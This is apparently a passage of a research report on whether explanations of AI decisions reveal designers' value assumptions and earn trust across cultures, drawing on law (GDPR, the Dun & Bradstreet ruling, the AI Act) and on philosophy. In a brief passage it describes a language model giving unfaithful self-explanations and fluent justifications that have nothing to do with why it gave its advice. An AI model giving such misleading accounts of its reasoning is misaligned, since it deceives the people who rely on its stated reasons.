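# Can explanations of AI decisions reveal value assumptions and earn trust across cultures?

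## What explanations, value assumptions and culture mean here

Explainable AI (XAI) is a research field that develops methods for making the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. It grew as lenders, employers, hospitals and courts adopted statistical models that even their builders could not understand by reading them. Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, lists public acceptance, trust, accountability and the removal of discrimination among the field's motives. Another hope is that people who do not share the values of a system's designers might accept its decisions, or contest them effectively, if they knew the reasons.

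An explanation is an account of why a system produced a given output. A justification is an account of why that output, or the use of the system at all, is right or acceptable. A person can have an explanation without a justification. A value assumption is a judgment about what matters, and how much, that designers build into a system, knowingly or not.

### The claim and its three questions

The strongest form of the claim is that a person whose values differ from the designers' can notice the mismatch and contest the decision only if someone tells her why the system made it. Contesting a decision means challenging it and having someone reconsider it.

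In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh provides material for a careful version of this argument, although she writes about institutions in general, not culture. One of her cases is IMPACT, a model that Washington, D.C. introduced to score its schoolteachers as part of a reform begun in 2009. The city used the scores to help decide which teachers to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and dismissed teachers could find nobody to tell them what had counted against them. Vredenburgh argues that people in this position lose what she calls informed self-advocacy, which includes the abilities to present their interests and values to those who make the rules, to plan their own conduct around the rules, and to hold decision-makers to account for mistakes. People at the top of a hierarchy have authority but know only imperfectly what those below them want and value,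 so their rules will sometimes be wrong. When people cannot realistically opt out, as with the police or the credit system, they need a way to correct these errors, which requires knowing how the rules work. A teacher who thinks that patience with weak pupils is a large part of good teaching cannot object to its absence from her score until she learns what the score includes.

The weakest part of the claim is the word "only". Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but they argue that such cases are too rare and scattered to justify a right to one. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, argues that the moral reasons for wanting explanations call for something that is difficult, perhaps impossible, to extract from automated systems. An auditor may also find a misfit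 by comparing the outcomes of ten thousand applicants, without an explanation of any single case. The claim is strongest for the applicant herself, who usually sees just her own outcome.

Three separate questions sit inside it, and they call for different evidence.

Whether explanations reveal the value assumptions in a system is a question about how well explanation methods work. The most direct evidence comes from technical tests, especially those in which researchers plant a known preference in a model and check whether the explanation exposes it. Experiments on language models and their stated reasons extend this approach. Legal texts also matter because some laws already require organisations to explain their decisions, which affects what people get to see.

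Experiments alone cannot settle whether an explanation can justify a decision to someone who holds other values, because that depends on what counts as a good reason and for whom. The answer has to come mainly from philosophical argument, though psychological research adds evidence on what people in different places accept as an explanation.

Do explanations change trust, and does the effect vary across cultural settings? Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of an explanation, while interviews, surveys and field studies show how people use explanations of real decisions. Most participants in these studies are Western. *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, by Peters and Carman (2024), found no study that tested whether people from collectivist and individualist cultures respond differently to explanations that cite a system's inner states.

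### Where value judgments enter a system

Kasirzadeh's running example is Nora, a competent applicant whom a hiring algorithm rejects. The algorithm has learned from past cases to predict job performance from a CV. People made most of the choices that determine Nora's result before the algorithm processed her CV. Value judgments can enter an AI system at the following points, though few systems involve all of them.

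- The target, meaning the quantity the system predicts. A bank wants to find creditworthy borrowers and settles for predicting missed payments, an example from *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023).
- The labels, which sort past cases into good and bad. If an employer labels punctual staff as good, workers who cannot afford to live near the office start at a disadvantage.
- The features, or what the system takes into account about a person. Nora's CV records how long she stayed in each job and omits the hardship she overcame to get there.
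- The objective, which defines success in training. An objective that counts every error equally lets a model do badly on a small minority, because their errors barely move the total.
- The decision threshold, the score at which "no" becomes "yes". A clinic that fears missed cancers sets it low and accepts more false alarms.
- The preference data, in which human raters pick the better of two answers from a language model. Raters who prize tact over bluntness will produce a tactful model.
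- The written instructions that an operator gives to a language model. A company may tell its assistant to take no side on abortion.

The choice of target deserves the most suspicion because every later step serves it. Both Kasirzadeh and *Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* cite a healthcare algorithm meant to direct extra care to the patients who needed it most. Its designers measured need by the cost of a patient's care, which disadvantaged Black patients. When a group receives less care for the same illness, its members cost less to treat, so a model that predicts cost will rank them as healthier than they are. Collecting more records would not have helped, because additional data only make a model better at capturing a flawed target, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019) notes that an employer may have another target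 available that serves the business at least as well and does less harm to a protected group.

A threshold also contains a value judgment, though it looks more technical. Let *p* be the predicted probability that an applicant would do well, *a* how much the firm minds a bad hire, and *b* how much it minds rejecting a good applicant. The expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *a* from hiring and *p* × *b* from rejecting, so hiring has the lower expected loss when *p* is greater than *a* / (*a* + *b*). A firm that minds a bad hire four times as much as rejecting a good applicant should hire only above 0.8, while a firm that minds both equally should hire above 0.5. If Nora scores 0.62, the first firm rejects her and the second hires her, even though the model, CV and prediction are the same. The data do not determine the ratio of *a* to *b*. Kasirzadeh uses the philosophical notion of inductive risk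 to make the general point that any prediction may be wrong, and that deciding which kind of error is worse is an ethical and political matter.

Even the aims that engineers regard as neutral involve such judgments. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) examines the values stated in machine-learning research papers and argues that accuracy and efficiency become politically loaded once researchers rank them above other values and decide how to measure them.

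### Four families of explanation

Some models need no separate explanation. In *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence*, Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2020) call a model interpretable when a person can read it and analyse it part by part, as with a small decision tree. They treat interpretability as a matter of degree and place deep neural networks, which may contain many millions of numerical parameters, near the least interpretable end. If Nora's employer had used a scorecard that gave two points for a degree and one for each year in her last post, she could have seen the employer's priorities and disputed them.

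Researchers explain an opaque model by applying a method afterwards, which gives the person an account of the model rather than the model itself. In *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025) report a persistent criticism that some of the most popular of these methods approximate the model's behaviour around one case and may miss its underlying nature. Accounts of why an opaque system gave its output fall into four families.

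Feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for the output. The two best-known methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME fits a simple linear model to the opaque model's behaviour near one case and reports the linear model's weights. SHAP treats the features as players in a cooperative game and uses a method from game theory for fairly dividing a payout that players earned together. An attribution for Nora might start from the average applicant's score of 0.70, subtract 0.12 for her short stay in her last job and add 0.04 for her degree, which gives 0.62.

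A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to be different for the output to change. For example, the firm would have hired Nora if she had stayed two years longer in that job. Counterfactuals are easy to understand and suggest what to do next. Kasirzadeh warns about a similar kind of explanation, which compares the person with someone else. Telling a man that he would have got the credit card if he had John's age and salary is clear, but it may hide the main reasons for the refusal.

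To study a model's internals, researchers look for patterns of activity in the network that correspond to a concept, such as gender or harm, then strengthen or suppress a pattern and observe whether the output changes. This takes access to the model and considerable skill, so a person affected by a decision would normally learn the results from an auditor or the developer.

In self-explanation, which is unique to language models, a model gives reasons for its own answers, including in written reasoning before the answer. It is the only family of explanations that is written in ordinary prose and can name values. But a model produces these reasons the same way it produces any other text, and they may not be faithful, meaning they may not describe what actually produced the output.

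Kasirzadeh found in 2021 that most XAI work dealt with the influence of particular features or how the model processes them. Much less of it dealt with the choices through which values enter, such as why the training data contained these people or why the designers represented a person by these features. Nora's attribution explains the 0.62 but not the 0.8 that ruled her out. Her counterfactual shows where the line is but not why it was drawn there. In the healthcare case, an attribution could accurately report that past bills and diagnoses drove a patient's score without telling her that the score measured cost when she thought it measured illness. She might learn more from documents about the design than from any of the four families of explanation.

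An explanation also needs a recipient who can use it. Atakishiyev and colleagues recall a 1983 BBC interview in which the physicist Richard Feynman, asked why magnets repel each other, replied in effect that the answer depended on what the interviewer already knew. They complain that most current methods ignore the recipient. If background knowledge matters that much, culture quite possibly does too.

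### Culture, and country as its stand-in

UNESCO's Universal Declaration on Cultural Diversity describes culture as the distinctive spiritual, material, intellectual and emotional features of a society or social group, including ways of living together and value systems as well as the arts. Scholars have never agreed on a definition, and two anthropologists counted 164 in 1952. This report follows Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), who summarise what most definitions have in common in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*. They describe culture as a relatively stable set of values, beliefs, norms, traditions and artifacts that a population shares. The everyday meaning of the word also varies. In *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (2026), a survey across several world regions, Europeans tended to mention music, art and literature when asked what the word meant, respondents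 in Asia mentioned nation, ancestors and heritage, and those in Sub-Saharan Africa focused on language and practices.

Very few studies measure any of this directly. Most instead record which country a participant comes from. Country is a convenient proxy because schools, laws and media largely follow national borders, governments publish statistics by country, and the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede supplied national scores for work-related values that anybody could look up. Research on language technology also uses this proxy. Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, looked at 57 papers from 2022 to 2024 that dealt with culture, a sample they do not claim is exhaustive, and found that 36% used nationality to mark cultural boundaries. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) uses country too, citing common practice, but concedes that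 this may reinforce the stereotype of a homogeneous national culture. Some datasets use even broader categories. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) criticises one that puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label.

Country can stand in for culture only if people share similar values within a country and those values differ between countries. Taras and colleagues tested this on 558 studies that used Hofstede's framework and found that about 80% of the variation in values lay within countries. They suggest that it may make more sense to speak of the cultures of professions or social classes. The figure applies to one much-criticised set of questions, mostly about work, but other data suggest something similar. In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) analysed three large international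 surveys, one covering 62 countries and almost 85,000 people. They found more agreement than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. Only values to do with conformity seemed well suited to distinguishing cultures.

Everyday customs may divide people more sharply, including people within the same country. Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026), in *Common to Whom?*, asked people in five regions of India about matters such as the usual gift for new parents, which was bangles in the South and clothes in the East and West. Every region had its own consensus answer on 132 questions, but all five regions agreed on only 52 of those (39.4%). The evidence is weaker than that percentage suggests, since each region had only five respondents and the scoring counted "silk" and "silk and cotton" as different answers. Still, a system adapted to "Indian culture" would have to choose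 which region's customs to follow where they differ.

Comparisons of countries can confuse national culture with other differences between the people studied. If office workers in Tokyo trust an explained AI decision more than students in Ohio do, the cause may be national culture, age, occupation or experience with software. People may well also hold values that clash with those of a designer who lives in the same city.

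### Trust, reliance and calibrated trust

Trust is the belief that a system will perform well, and reliance is acting on its output. A caseworker may rely on a risk score she distrusts because her manager insists, and a patient may trust a diagnostic program but follow his doctor's advice instead. Asking people how much they trust a system therefore doesn't measure whether they would follow its advice.

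Trust is calibrated when it matches how good the system is, so more trust is not always better. Suppose a system is right 70% of the time, and one user expects it to be right 85% of the time while another expects 50%. An explanation that raises both expectations by ten points brings the second user closer to the truth but moves the first further from it. Researchers who reported only the average rise would count the explanation as a success.

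Calibration also depends on an agreed standard of "good", which people with different values may not share. Suppose the firm that rejected Nora had chosen to predict who would resign within a year, and the system did this very well. The firm's trust in the system would be calibrated. Nora might accept every figure the firm showed her and still object that likely resignation is a poor reason to reject anyone. Evidence of accuracy would not answer her objection, because she disagrees with the firm's choice of what to predict.

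## What laws and courts require an explanation to contain

A law that entitled Nora to an explanation could require the firm to do one or more of three things. The firm might have to name the factors that counted against her, such as her short stay in her last job. It might have to say why it uses that factor, perhaps because past employees with short stays tended to resign. Or it might have to defend its value judgments, such as treating a bad hire as four times as bad as rejecting a good applicant. Most of the laws below require the factors in some form. A few require a partial account of why they are used, and none clearly requires an organisation to defend its values.

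### The GDPR and the right to an explanation

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 lets her see the data the organisation holds about her. For automated decisions of this kind, it also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and expected consequences of the processing.

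For years lawyers disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, a part of the preamble that guides interpretation but isn't binding. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) describes a split between scholars who saw a very limited right to be informed and those who saw a full right to explanation. National courts tended to be cautious. By Górski's account, an appeal court in Amsterdam required a company to disclose only the weights its system gave to factors across all cases, and the Austrian Federal Administrative Court took a similar view.

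It was also unclear who had made the decision. Lenders often buy credit scores from an agency, which can argue that it only calculated a number and that the lender made the decision. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that credit scoring is itself an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on the score to establish, implement or terminate a contract. The judgment did not settle what information the person scored must receive, as the law firm Arthur Cox points out in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

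That answer came in the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile telephone operator had refused a woman, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract that would have cost ten euros a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet (D&B) had found her not creditworthy enough. When she asked how D&B had reached that result, it told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her, including a score, made her credit standing look very good, which contradicted the assessment.

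The Court held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation", both of how the mechanism worked and of the result in their own case. However complex the system is, the organisation must describe concisely and intelligibly the procedure and principles that it actually applied to the person's data. Neither a formula nor a description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. The person must be able to understand which of her data the system used. The Court suggested that in a case like CK's, it might be enough to tell her to what extent different data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation.

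This settled the old dispute about whether the right exists. It also makes the Amsterdam position hard to defend, since a list of average weights does not explain an individual result. The Court reasoned that people cannot fully use their rights to state their view and contest a decision if they do not understand the reasons for it. This resembles Vredenburgh's argument for informed self-advocacy.

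The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement, so an explanation of some other calculation would breach the law, however clear and persuasive it was. If D&B's real profile of CK differed from the one it had described to her, the company must explain the difference.

CK may still be unable to tell whether the explanation is true. The Vienna court that referred her case had appointed an expert, who thought she needed the formula, the value assigned to her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. So that she could check these, he also wanted D&B to list the scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. The CJEU did not adopt his requirements as the standard. It pointed out that she already had a separate right to check that her personal data were correct. Where an explanation would disclose trade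 secrets or other people's data, the company must give the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. In such cases a judge may be the only outsider able to check whether the explanation is faithful.

The Court did reject a blanket defence of secrecy. Austrian law had, as a rule, denied people access to information that would compromise a business or trade secret, and the judges held that a member state cannot decide in advance how to balance access against secrecy. American courts have been more accepting of secrecy. Górski cites the Wisconsin case of *Loomis* (2016), which concerned COMPAS, a proprietary program that predicts whether offenders will reoffend. The courts tolerated the program's opacity because the decision had a separate rationale.

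National courts' interpretation of the word "principles" will determine how far the European ruling reaches beyond factors. They could read it to include the organisation's reasons for using a factor. Guidelines from EU data protection authorities, revised in 2018, give some support to this reading. In the passage Górski quotes, the authorities expect an organisation to say which categories of data it used, why it considers them pertinent, and why the resulting profile is relevant to the decision. The guidelines are not binding, though the CJEU drew on them for other points in CK's case.

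An organisation could meet these requirements in full without revealing its values. D&B might tell CK that it uses age and address because people of her age in her district had missed more payments in the past. That would give a reason for using those factors, but it would not settle whether a company should hold her neighbours' debts against her, or how large a risk of non-payment justifies refusing someone a ten-euro telephone contract. The operator presumably answered the second question when it decided which scores were too low, but D&B need not mention that decision in its explanation.

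### The AI Act, the 2026 delay and the credit directive

The GDPR provisions cover decisions based solely on automated processing, so they do not help someone whose caseworker seriously considers a risk score before deciding. Such decisions can also go badly wrong. In the Dutch childcare benefits cases, which Górski also discusses, opaque risk-assessment tools contributed to discrimination against families, and officials relied on the results because a computer had produced them.

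Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, covers decisions that a person takes based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes systems used in employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected considers that these harm her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can demand a clear and meaningful explanation from the deployer, the organisation that used the system. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The article does not define "main elements", which could mean the main factors or the main grounds. It is unusual that the person's own view of the harm helps to trigger the duty, but the deployer does not have to explain the decision in terms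 of the values behind that view.

It is uncertain whether anyone can rely on Article 86 in December 2026. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. Days earlier, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the AI Omnibus, had postponed the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. For the systems in Annex III, those sections now apply from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is outside those sections and the Omnibus did not amend it, so it has formally applied since August.

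The postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk as well as duties for companies, as the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, notes in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). A company that receives a request in December 2026 could therefore argue that no system yet counts as high-risk in law, so it owes nobody an Article 86 explanation. The applicant could reply that legislators meant to give businesses time to comply with technical requirements, and that they left both her right and the list in Annex III unchanged. The Omnibus supports her on the purpose of the delay, which it attributes mainly to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities. But the company has the better argument on the wording, because Article 86 depends on a category whose defining rule does not yet apply. Until a court decides, applicants cannot count on the right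 before December 2027.

Some systems may be exempt for much longer. If a high-risk system was already in use before Chapter III applies, the amended Article 111 brings its operators under the Act only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption extends to later copies of the same model. A recruiter who introduces a screening tool in 2026 and leaves its design unchanged might never have to give an Article 86 explanation for its results. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

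The delay does not suspend the GDPR rights that CK used, which the AI Act leaves intact. Those rights may change, though. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, complains in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the European Commission has reopened the GDPR as part of the same drive for "simplification".

Consumers who apply for loans have another right to an explanation, under Article 18(8) of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states must apply from 20 November 2026. The lender must give them a clear and comprehensible explanation of how it assessed their creditworthiness, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision. Górski observes that this duty applies whenever the assessment involves automated processing, so a lender cannot avoid it by having an employee approve the result. He also concludes that Article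 86 of the AI Act does not cover credit scoring, because it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right.

The directive is vague about what the lender must say. Górski lists possible readings, from a bare statement that the lender used AI to a full set of formulas, and argues that courts should require a legal justification as well as a technical account. Legislators also made some of the value judgments themselves by limiting what lenders may count against a borrower, whether or not she asks for an explanation. Article 18(3) requires lenders to base the assessment on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances, and to use only what is necessary and proportionate to the loan.

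### The United States, China, Brazil and South Korea

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires them to state the specific principal reasons. A lender may not say only that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or scored too low. But under the regulation's official commentary, the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had lived at the address for too short a time. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must name it, even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan. Of the rules discussed here, this one most clearly separates the factors from the reasons for using them.

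Article 20 of Brazil's data protection law lets people request a review of decisions made solely by automated means that affect their interests, including decisions about their credit or professional profile. On request, the organisation must provide clear and adequate information about the criteria and procedures it used, so a list of factors is not enough. The organisation may withhold commercial secrets, but the national data protection authority may then audit the system for discrimination. An audit lets the regulator look for unfair treatment that the applicant could not detect.

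Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law requires automated decisions to be transparent and their outcomes to be fair and impartial. It also forbids unreasonable differences in the prices and terms that people receive, so a customer who pays more than her neighbour for the same hotel room has a complaint about fairness whether or not the company explains its pricing model. If an automated decision significantly affects someone's rights and interests, that person may ask for an explanation and may refuse a decision made only by automated means. The article does not specify what the explanation must contain.

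South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, comes closest to the language of the CJEU. Under the Act, affected people should be able to receive a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria and principles behind an AI system's final result, as far as this is technically and reasonably possible. Companies that offer "high-impact" AI must also prepare and carry out a plan for explaining results and the main criteria behind them, and for giving an overview of the training data. The overview adds information that an account of a single decision usually leaves out. But the qualification about technical possibility may allow a Korean company to argue that its model is too complex to explain, a defence that the CJEU has ruled out for companies in Europe.

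### Whether the law adapts explanations to culture

The GDPR requires organisations to adapt what they tell people, but mainly by making it simpler. Article 12 requires clear and plain language, particularly in information meant for children. Recital 58 recommends pictures or diagrams where appropriate, and the EU guidelines recommend "real, tangible examples". Recital 4 lists cultural, religious and linguistic diversity among the things the regulation respects, but neither Article 12 nor Article 15 requires organisations to adapt explanations to a cultural group. The American, Brazilian, Chinese and Korean provisions described above don't require this either.

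European law might still allow an individual to challenge an explanation whose assumptions make sense only to people with a particular upbringing. The CJEU reads Article 12 as meant to ensure that the person concerned can fully understand the information, so someone without that upbringing could argue that the organisation had not met its duty to her. Her claim would be about her own understanding, so she would not have to prove what her culture as a whole finds intelligible. This argument would not help someone who understood the explanation but rejected the values behind the decision.

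The judges in CK's case faced a small version of the cultural problem because the GDPR is law in all the EU's official languages, and its wording differs between them. Where the English version has "meaningful", the Dutch and Portuguese versions use a word closer to "useful", the Romanian to "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish to "significant". The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so information should be useful, relevant and important as well as intelligible. A person's values may affect what she finds useful or important, but the Court did not consider this. It went on to define the duty by what the organisation had done with the data.

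UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, a non-binding text that member states adopted in 2021, covers both explainability and cultural diversity at length. It calls for people to have access to the reasons for decisions that affect their rights and freedoms, and for information appropriate to its recipients and to the context. It treats diversity and inclusiveness as one of its basic values and has a policy chapter on culture, which is partly about heritage and languages. Its principle of fairness mentions the needs of different cultural systems and language groups, but only in calling for the benefits of AI to reach everybody. A government could reasonably read "context" in the explainability passage to include culture, although the passage does not name it.

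A legal right to an explanation can also take years to produce one. An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, and its decision became final. D&B gave her nothing further, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, concluded that the company had already told her enough. More than five years later, the CJEU sent the case back to Vienna with its answers. The judgment establishes what explanation D&B owes her, but only evidence about people and systems could show whether she would understand it or whether it would make the refusal seem any fairer to her.

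## Philosophical arguments on explaining and justifying a decision

Suppose a hospital doctor asks a health assistant built on a language model for advice about Elena, a 74-year-old patient with incurable cancer that has spread. Her son has asked the doctor to let the family deal with the news. The assistant advises the doctor to tell Elena directly that she is dying, because she is competent, meaning she can understand her situation and make decisions about it.

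Suppose also that this explanation is faithful. The assistant gave its advice because Elena is competent, and if she had had advanced dementia, it would have told the doctor to speak to her son instead. Her son understands and believes the explanation but still thinks the advice is wrong. In his view, a family has a duty to bear such news for a dying mother, even when she is competent.

More information about the assistant would not change the son's mind. The doctor can get from "she is competent" to "tell her" only by assuming that a competent person's claim to know about her own life and make her own decisions outweighs her family's claim to protect her. This is a value assumption. An investigator might trace it to the training data, the people who rated the model's answers, or the operator's instructions. But if the raters turned out to have preferred frank answers, the son could reply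 that the raters were wrong too.

A fact may both explain a piece of advice and justify it. Elena's competence explains the advice to everyone but justifies it only to people who accept the premise.

Kasirzadeh uses Nora, the rejected job applicant, to show that an explanation can be true and understandable but still bad. If the hiring model takes gender into account, "because you are a woman" may accurately explain her rejection, but she has good legal and ethical grounds for refusing to accept that explanation. Elena's son has a weaker case than Nora because American medical practice, for one, supports the assistant.

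### How people differ about telling the patient

Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues (1995), in *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy*, asked 800 people aged 65 or older about a case much like Elena's. They recruited 200 people from each of four ethnic groups at 31 senior centres in Los Angeles County. In the case, a physician finds that a patient's cancer has spread and believes it is incurable. The table gives the share of each group who thought the physician should tell the patient, and the share who thought the patient should decide about life support.

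| Group | Tell the patient she has cancer | Tell her she will probably die | Leave life support to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| European American | 87% | 69% | 65% |
| African American | 88% | 63% | 60% |
| Mexican American | 65% | 48% | 41% |
| Korean American | 47% | 35% | 28% |

Ethnicity was more closely related to these answers than age, religion, income or education were. Most Korean Americans (57%) wanted the family to decide about life support. At least 90% of every group thought the physician should tell the family, so people disagreed mainly about whether the patient should hear the news too.

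Respondents also disagreed within each group. About three in ten European Americans did not want the physician to tell the patient that she would probably die, while about a third of Korean Americans wanted her to be told. Among Mexican Americans, 93% of those with an income of at least $10,000 a year favoured telling the patient her diagnosis, compared with 61% of those with lower incomes. The respondents were elderly volunteers from one county in the 1990s, so the percentages are a poor guide to what their ethnic groups think today, and an even poorer guide to opinion in Korea or Mexico.

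An interview helps to explain such answers. Korean Americans in a survey had opposed life-sustaining technology for themselves but favoured its use in general, which looked like a contradiction. *A Discourse of Relationships in Bioethics* (1998) resolves it through a conversation with a 79-year-old respondent. It reports that elderly Korean Americans expected families to protect a gravely ill relative from the diagnosis and to do everything to keep that relative alive. What a person wanted for herself was separate from what she owed her family, and the language of individual rights describes only the first. One interview cannot establish how many people reason this way, but it makes the son's position easier to recognise as an ethical view with its own duties, which a doctor might otherwise mistake for denial.

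Hospitals have faced the same conflict without AI. *Cultural Differences in Patients' Preferences for Paternalism*, a 2022 study of Mexican and American patients, retells the case of Mrs. Y, a sixty-year-old Japanese American woman who came to an emergency room with a fever and bruises. Doctors told her family that she had leukaemia, and the family insisted on their right to keep the diagnosis from her. The doctors told her anyway because they thought it essential that she make her own decisions. Even if they had explained their reasoning clearly to the family, the family would still have objected.

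A survey can show that many people reject the premise behind the assistant's advice, but even if most people favoured telling Elena, that would not prove that the doctor ought to tell her.

### Why an explanation may not be enough

Several legal scholars conclude that organisations should have to justify automated decisions as well as explain them. Malgieri (2021), in *“Just” Algorithms*, proposes a justification statement in which an organisation would prove in practical ways that its system is not unfair, discriminatory or obscure. The organisation might base this statement on an assessment of the system's impact. An article published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, similarly argues from the GDPR's accountability rules that an organisation should be able to demonstrate that the correlations it relies on are meaningful and unbiased. Malgieri and Pasquale (2023), in *Licensing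 high-risk artificial intelligence*, want organisations to provide the justification before deploying a high-risk system, as a condition of a licence.

These proposals would help Nora because the employer would have to justify using her gender, whereas an explanation would only have disclosed it. They would help Elena's son less. The hospital could prove that its assistant treats competent patients alike, follows the law and gives its reasons openly. But this justification would rest on the standards of a legal system that already ranks the patient's autonomy first, and he disputes that ranking.

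Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how someone arrived at a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is how she supports it. A judge has to set out the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them. If she relied on an expert, she cannot just write that the expert had decided. Nobody expects her to publish the firing patterns of her neurons or describe her stray thoughts during the hearing. Górski thinks that technical XAI methods offer the equivalent of those firing patterns. In earlier work, he and a colleague showed lawyers passages of text in which the software had marked the fragments that mattered most to its classification, and the lawyers were unsure what to make of them. A bank that gives a customer such material formally satisfies a transparency rule but leaves her no better able to argue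 with the bank, which Górski calls a regulatory fiction.

The comparison with judges also exposes a weakness in his proposal. Legal realists, from whom he takes part of it, emphasised that a judge may decide out of prejudice and then write an impeccable judgment. A language model could do something similar on a large scale. Górski suggests that such models might write the justifications for credit decisions, though he worries that they tend to state falsehoods and would add a layer of logical rules to constrain them. If Elena's son asked the assistant to defend its advice in terms he could accept, it might write movingly about how openness would let the family say goodbye. That might be a good argument, but it would have had nothing to do with why the assistant gave the advice.

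Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, go further and doubt that explanations from machines should reach the public at all. They say that giving reasons serves four purposes in law: first, it makes officials decide more carefully, because they know they will have to defend the result; second, it allows people to appeal; third, it treats both the official and the person affected as beings who act on reasons; and fourth, it strengthens the official's authority, since people more readily accept a decision that comes with reasons. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that the first purpose disappears when a model replaces the official, because a model does not care about its reputation or fear reversal on appeal. The second suffers because most explanations are rough approximations that a layperson cannot use. They doubt the third as well.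 Only the fourth remains, and they worry that an organisation could use fluent explanations to win acceptance for decisions that do not deserve it.

Their argument about the first purpose is too hasty. People still choose the assistant's instructions, and a hospital that expected to defend "competence outweighs the family's wishes" to families might think harder before adopting it. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues mention this possible effect on designers and deployers but assume it is small, without evidence either way. Their worry about authority is harder to dismiss in Elena's case. "Because she is competent" looks like a complete argument, so a busy doctor may not notice that it contains a contested premise.

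### Why a justification may need an explanation

The son could say what was wrong with the advice because he knew what it depended on. If the assistant had written only "Tell her", he might have guessed that the advice was based on a concern about lawsuits, or on an expectation that patients who know their prognosis choose better treatment, and he would have answered the wrong argument. An explanation identifies the premise that someone has to justify, even if it doesn't provide the justification.

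This supports Vredenburgh's case for informed self-advocacy and suggests what kind of explanation people need. In a 2018 passage that Wasserman Rozen and colleagues quote, Selbst and Barocas observed that most discussion treated explanation as opening the black box and describing its contents. One sentence stating the ranking of autonomy over family would be more useful to the son than an account of the network's inner workings.

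Brand and Nannini (2023), in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, defend explanations from the point of view of the person who uses the system. A doctor who follows the assistant without knowing the reasons for its advice becomes its instrument, and can only tell the son that the AI said so. Once she knows the reasons, she can compare them with her own principles and either adopt them as hers or reject the advice. The explanation lets a human being take responsibility for the advice, though Brand and Nannini don't claim that it makes the advice right.

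Their theory also includes a test for moral duties, taken from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard. Someone who claims that another person owes her a duty must accept that she would owe the same duty if they changed places. A business owner who demands that a bank judge her loan application on merit must agree that, as the banker, she would have to judge others on merit. The test rules out special pleading, but it doesn't settle the disagreement between Elena's doctor and the son. Both can pass it, because the doctor may sincerely want to hear the truth if she is ever dying, and the son may sincerely want his own children to keep it from him.

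Not every justification requires an explanation. The doctor could defend telling Elena with her own arguments, without mentioning the assistant. A hospital could justify relying on an opaque diagnostic model by pointing to its record of correct diagnoses. An explanation is needed when the justification depends on which considerations produced the result. A record of accuracy is little help in such cases, because questions like whether to tell Elena have no agreed correct answers to count.

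Self-advocacy is also difficult in this case because Elena, the person the advice most affects, does not know that she is dying. Explaining why the assistant recommended telling her would reveal it, which would settle the dispute in favour of autonomy before anyone had argued it. A right to an explanation normally belongs to the individual, which makes her the natural advocate for her own interests. In a family that regards the son as the proper advocate, he would receive the explanation instead. Defenders of the individual right can answer that he may act for Elena only if she appoints him. That answer is attractive, but it again relies on the premise that the son rejects.

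### Justifying a system and contesting one decision

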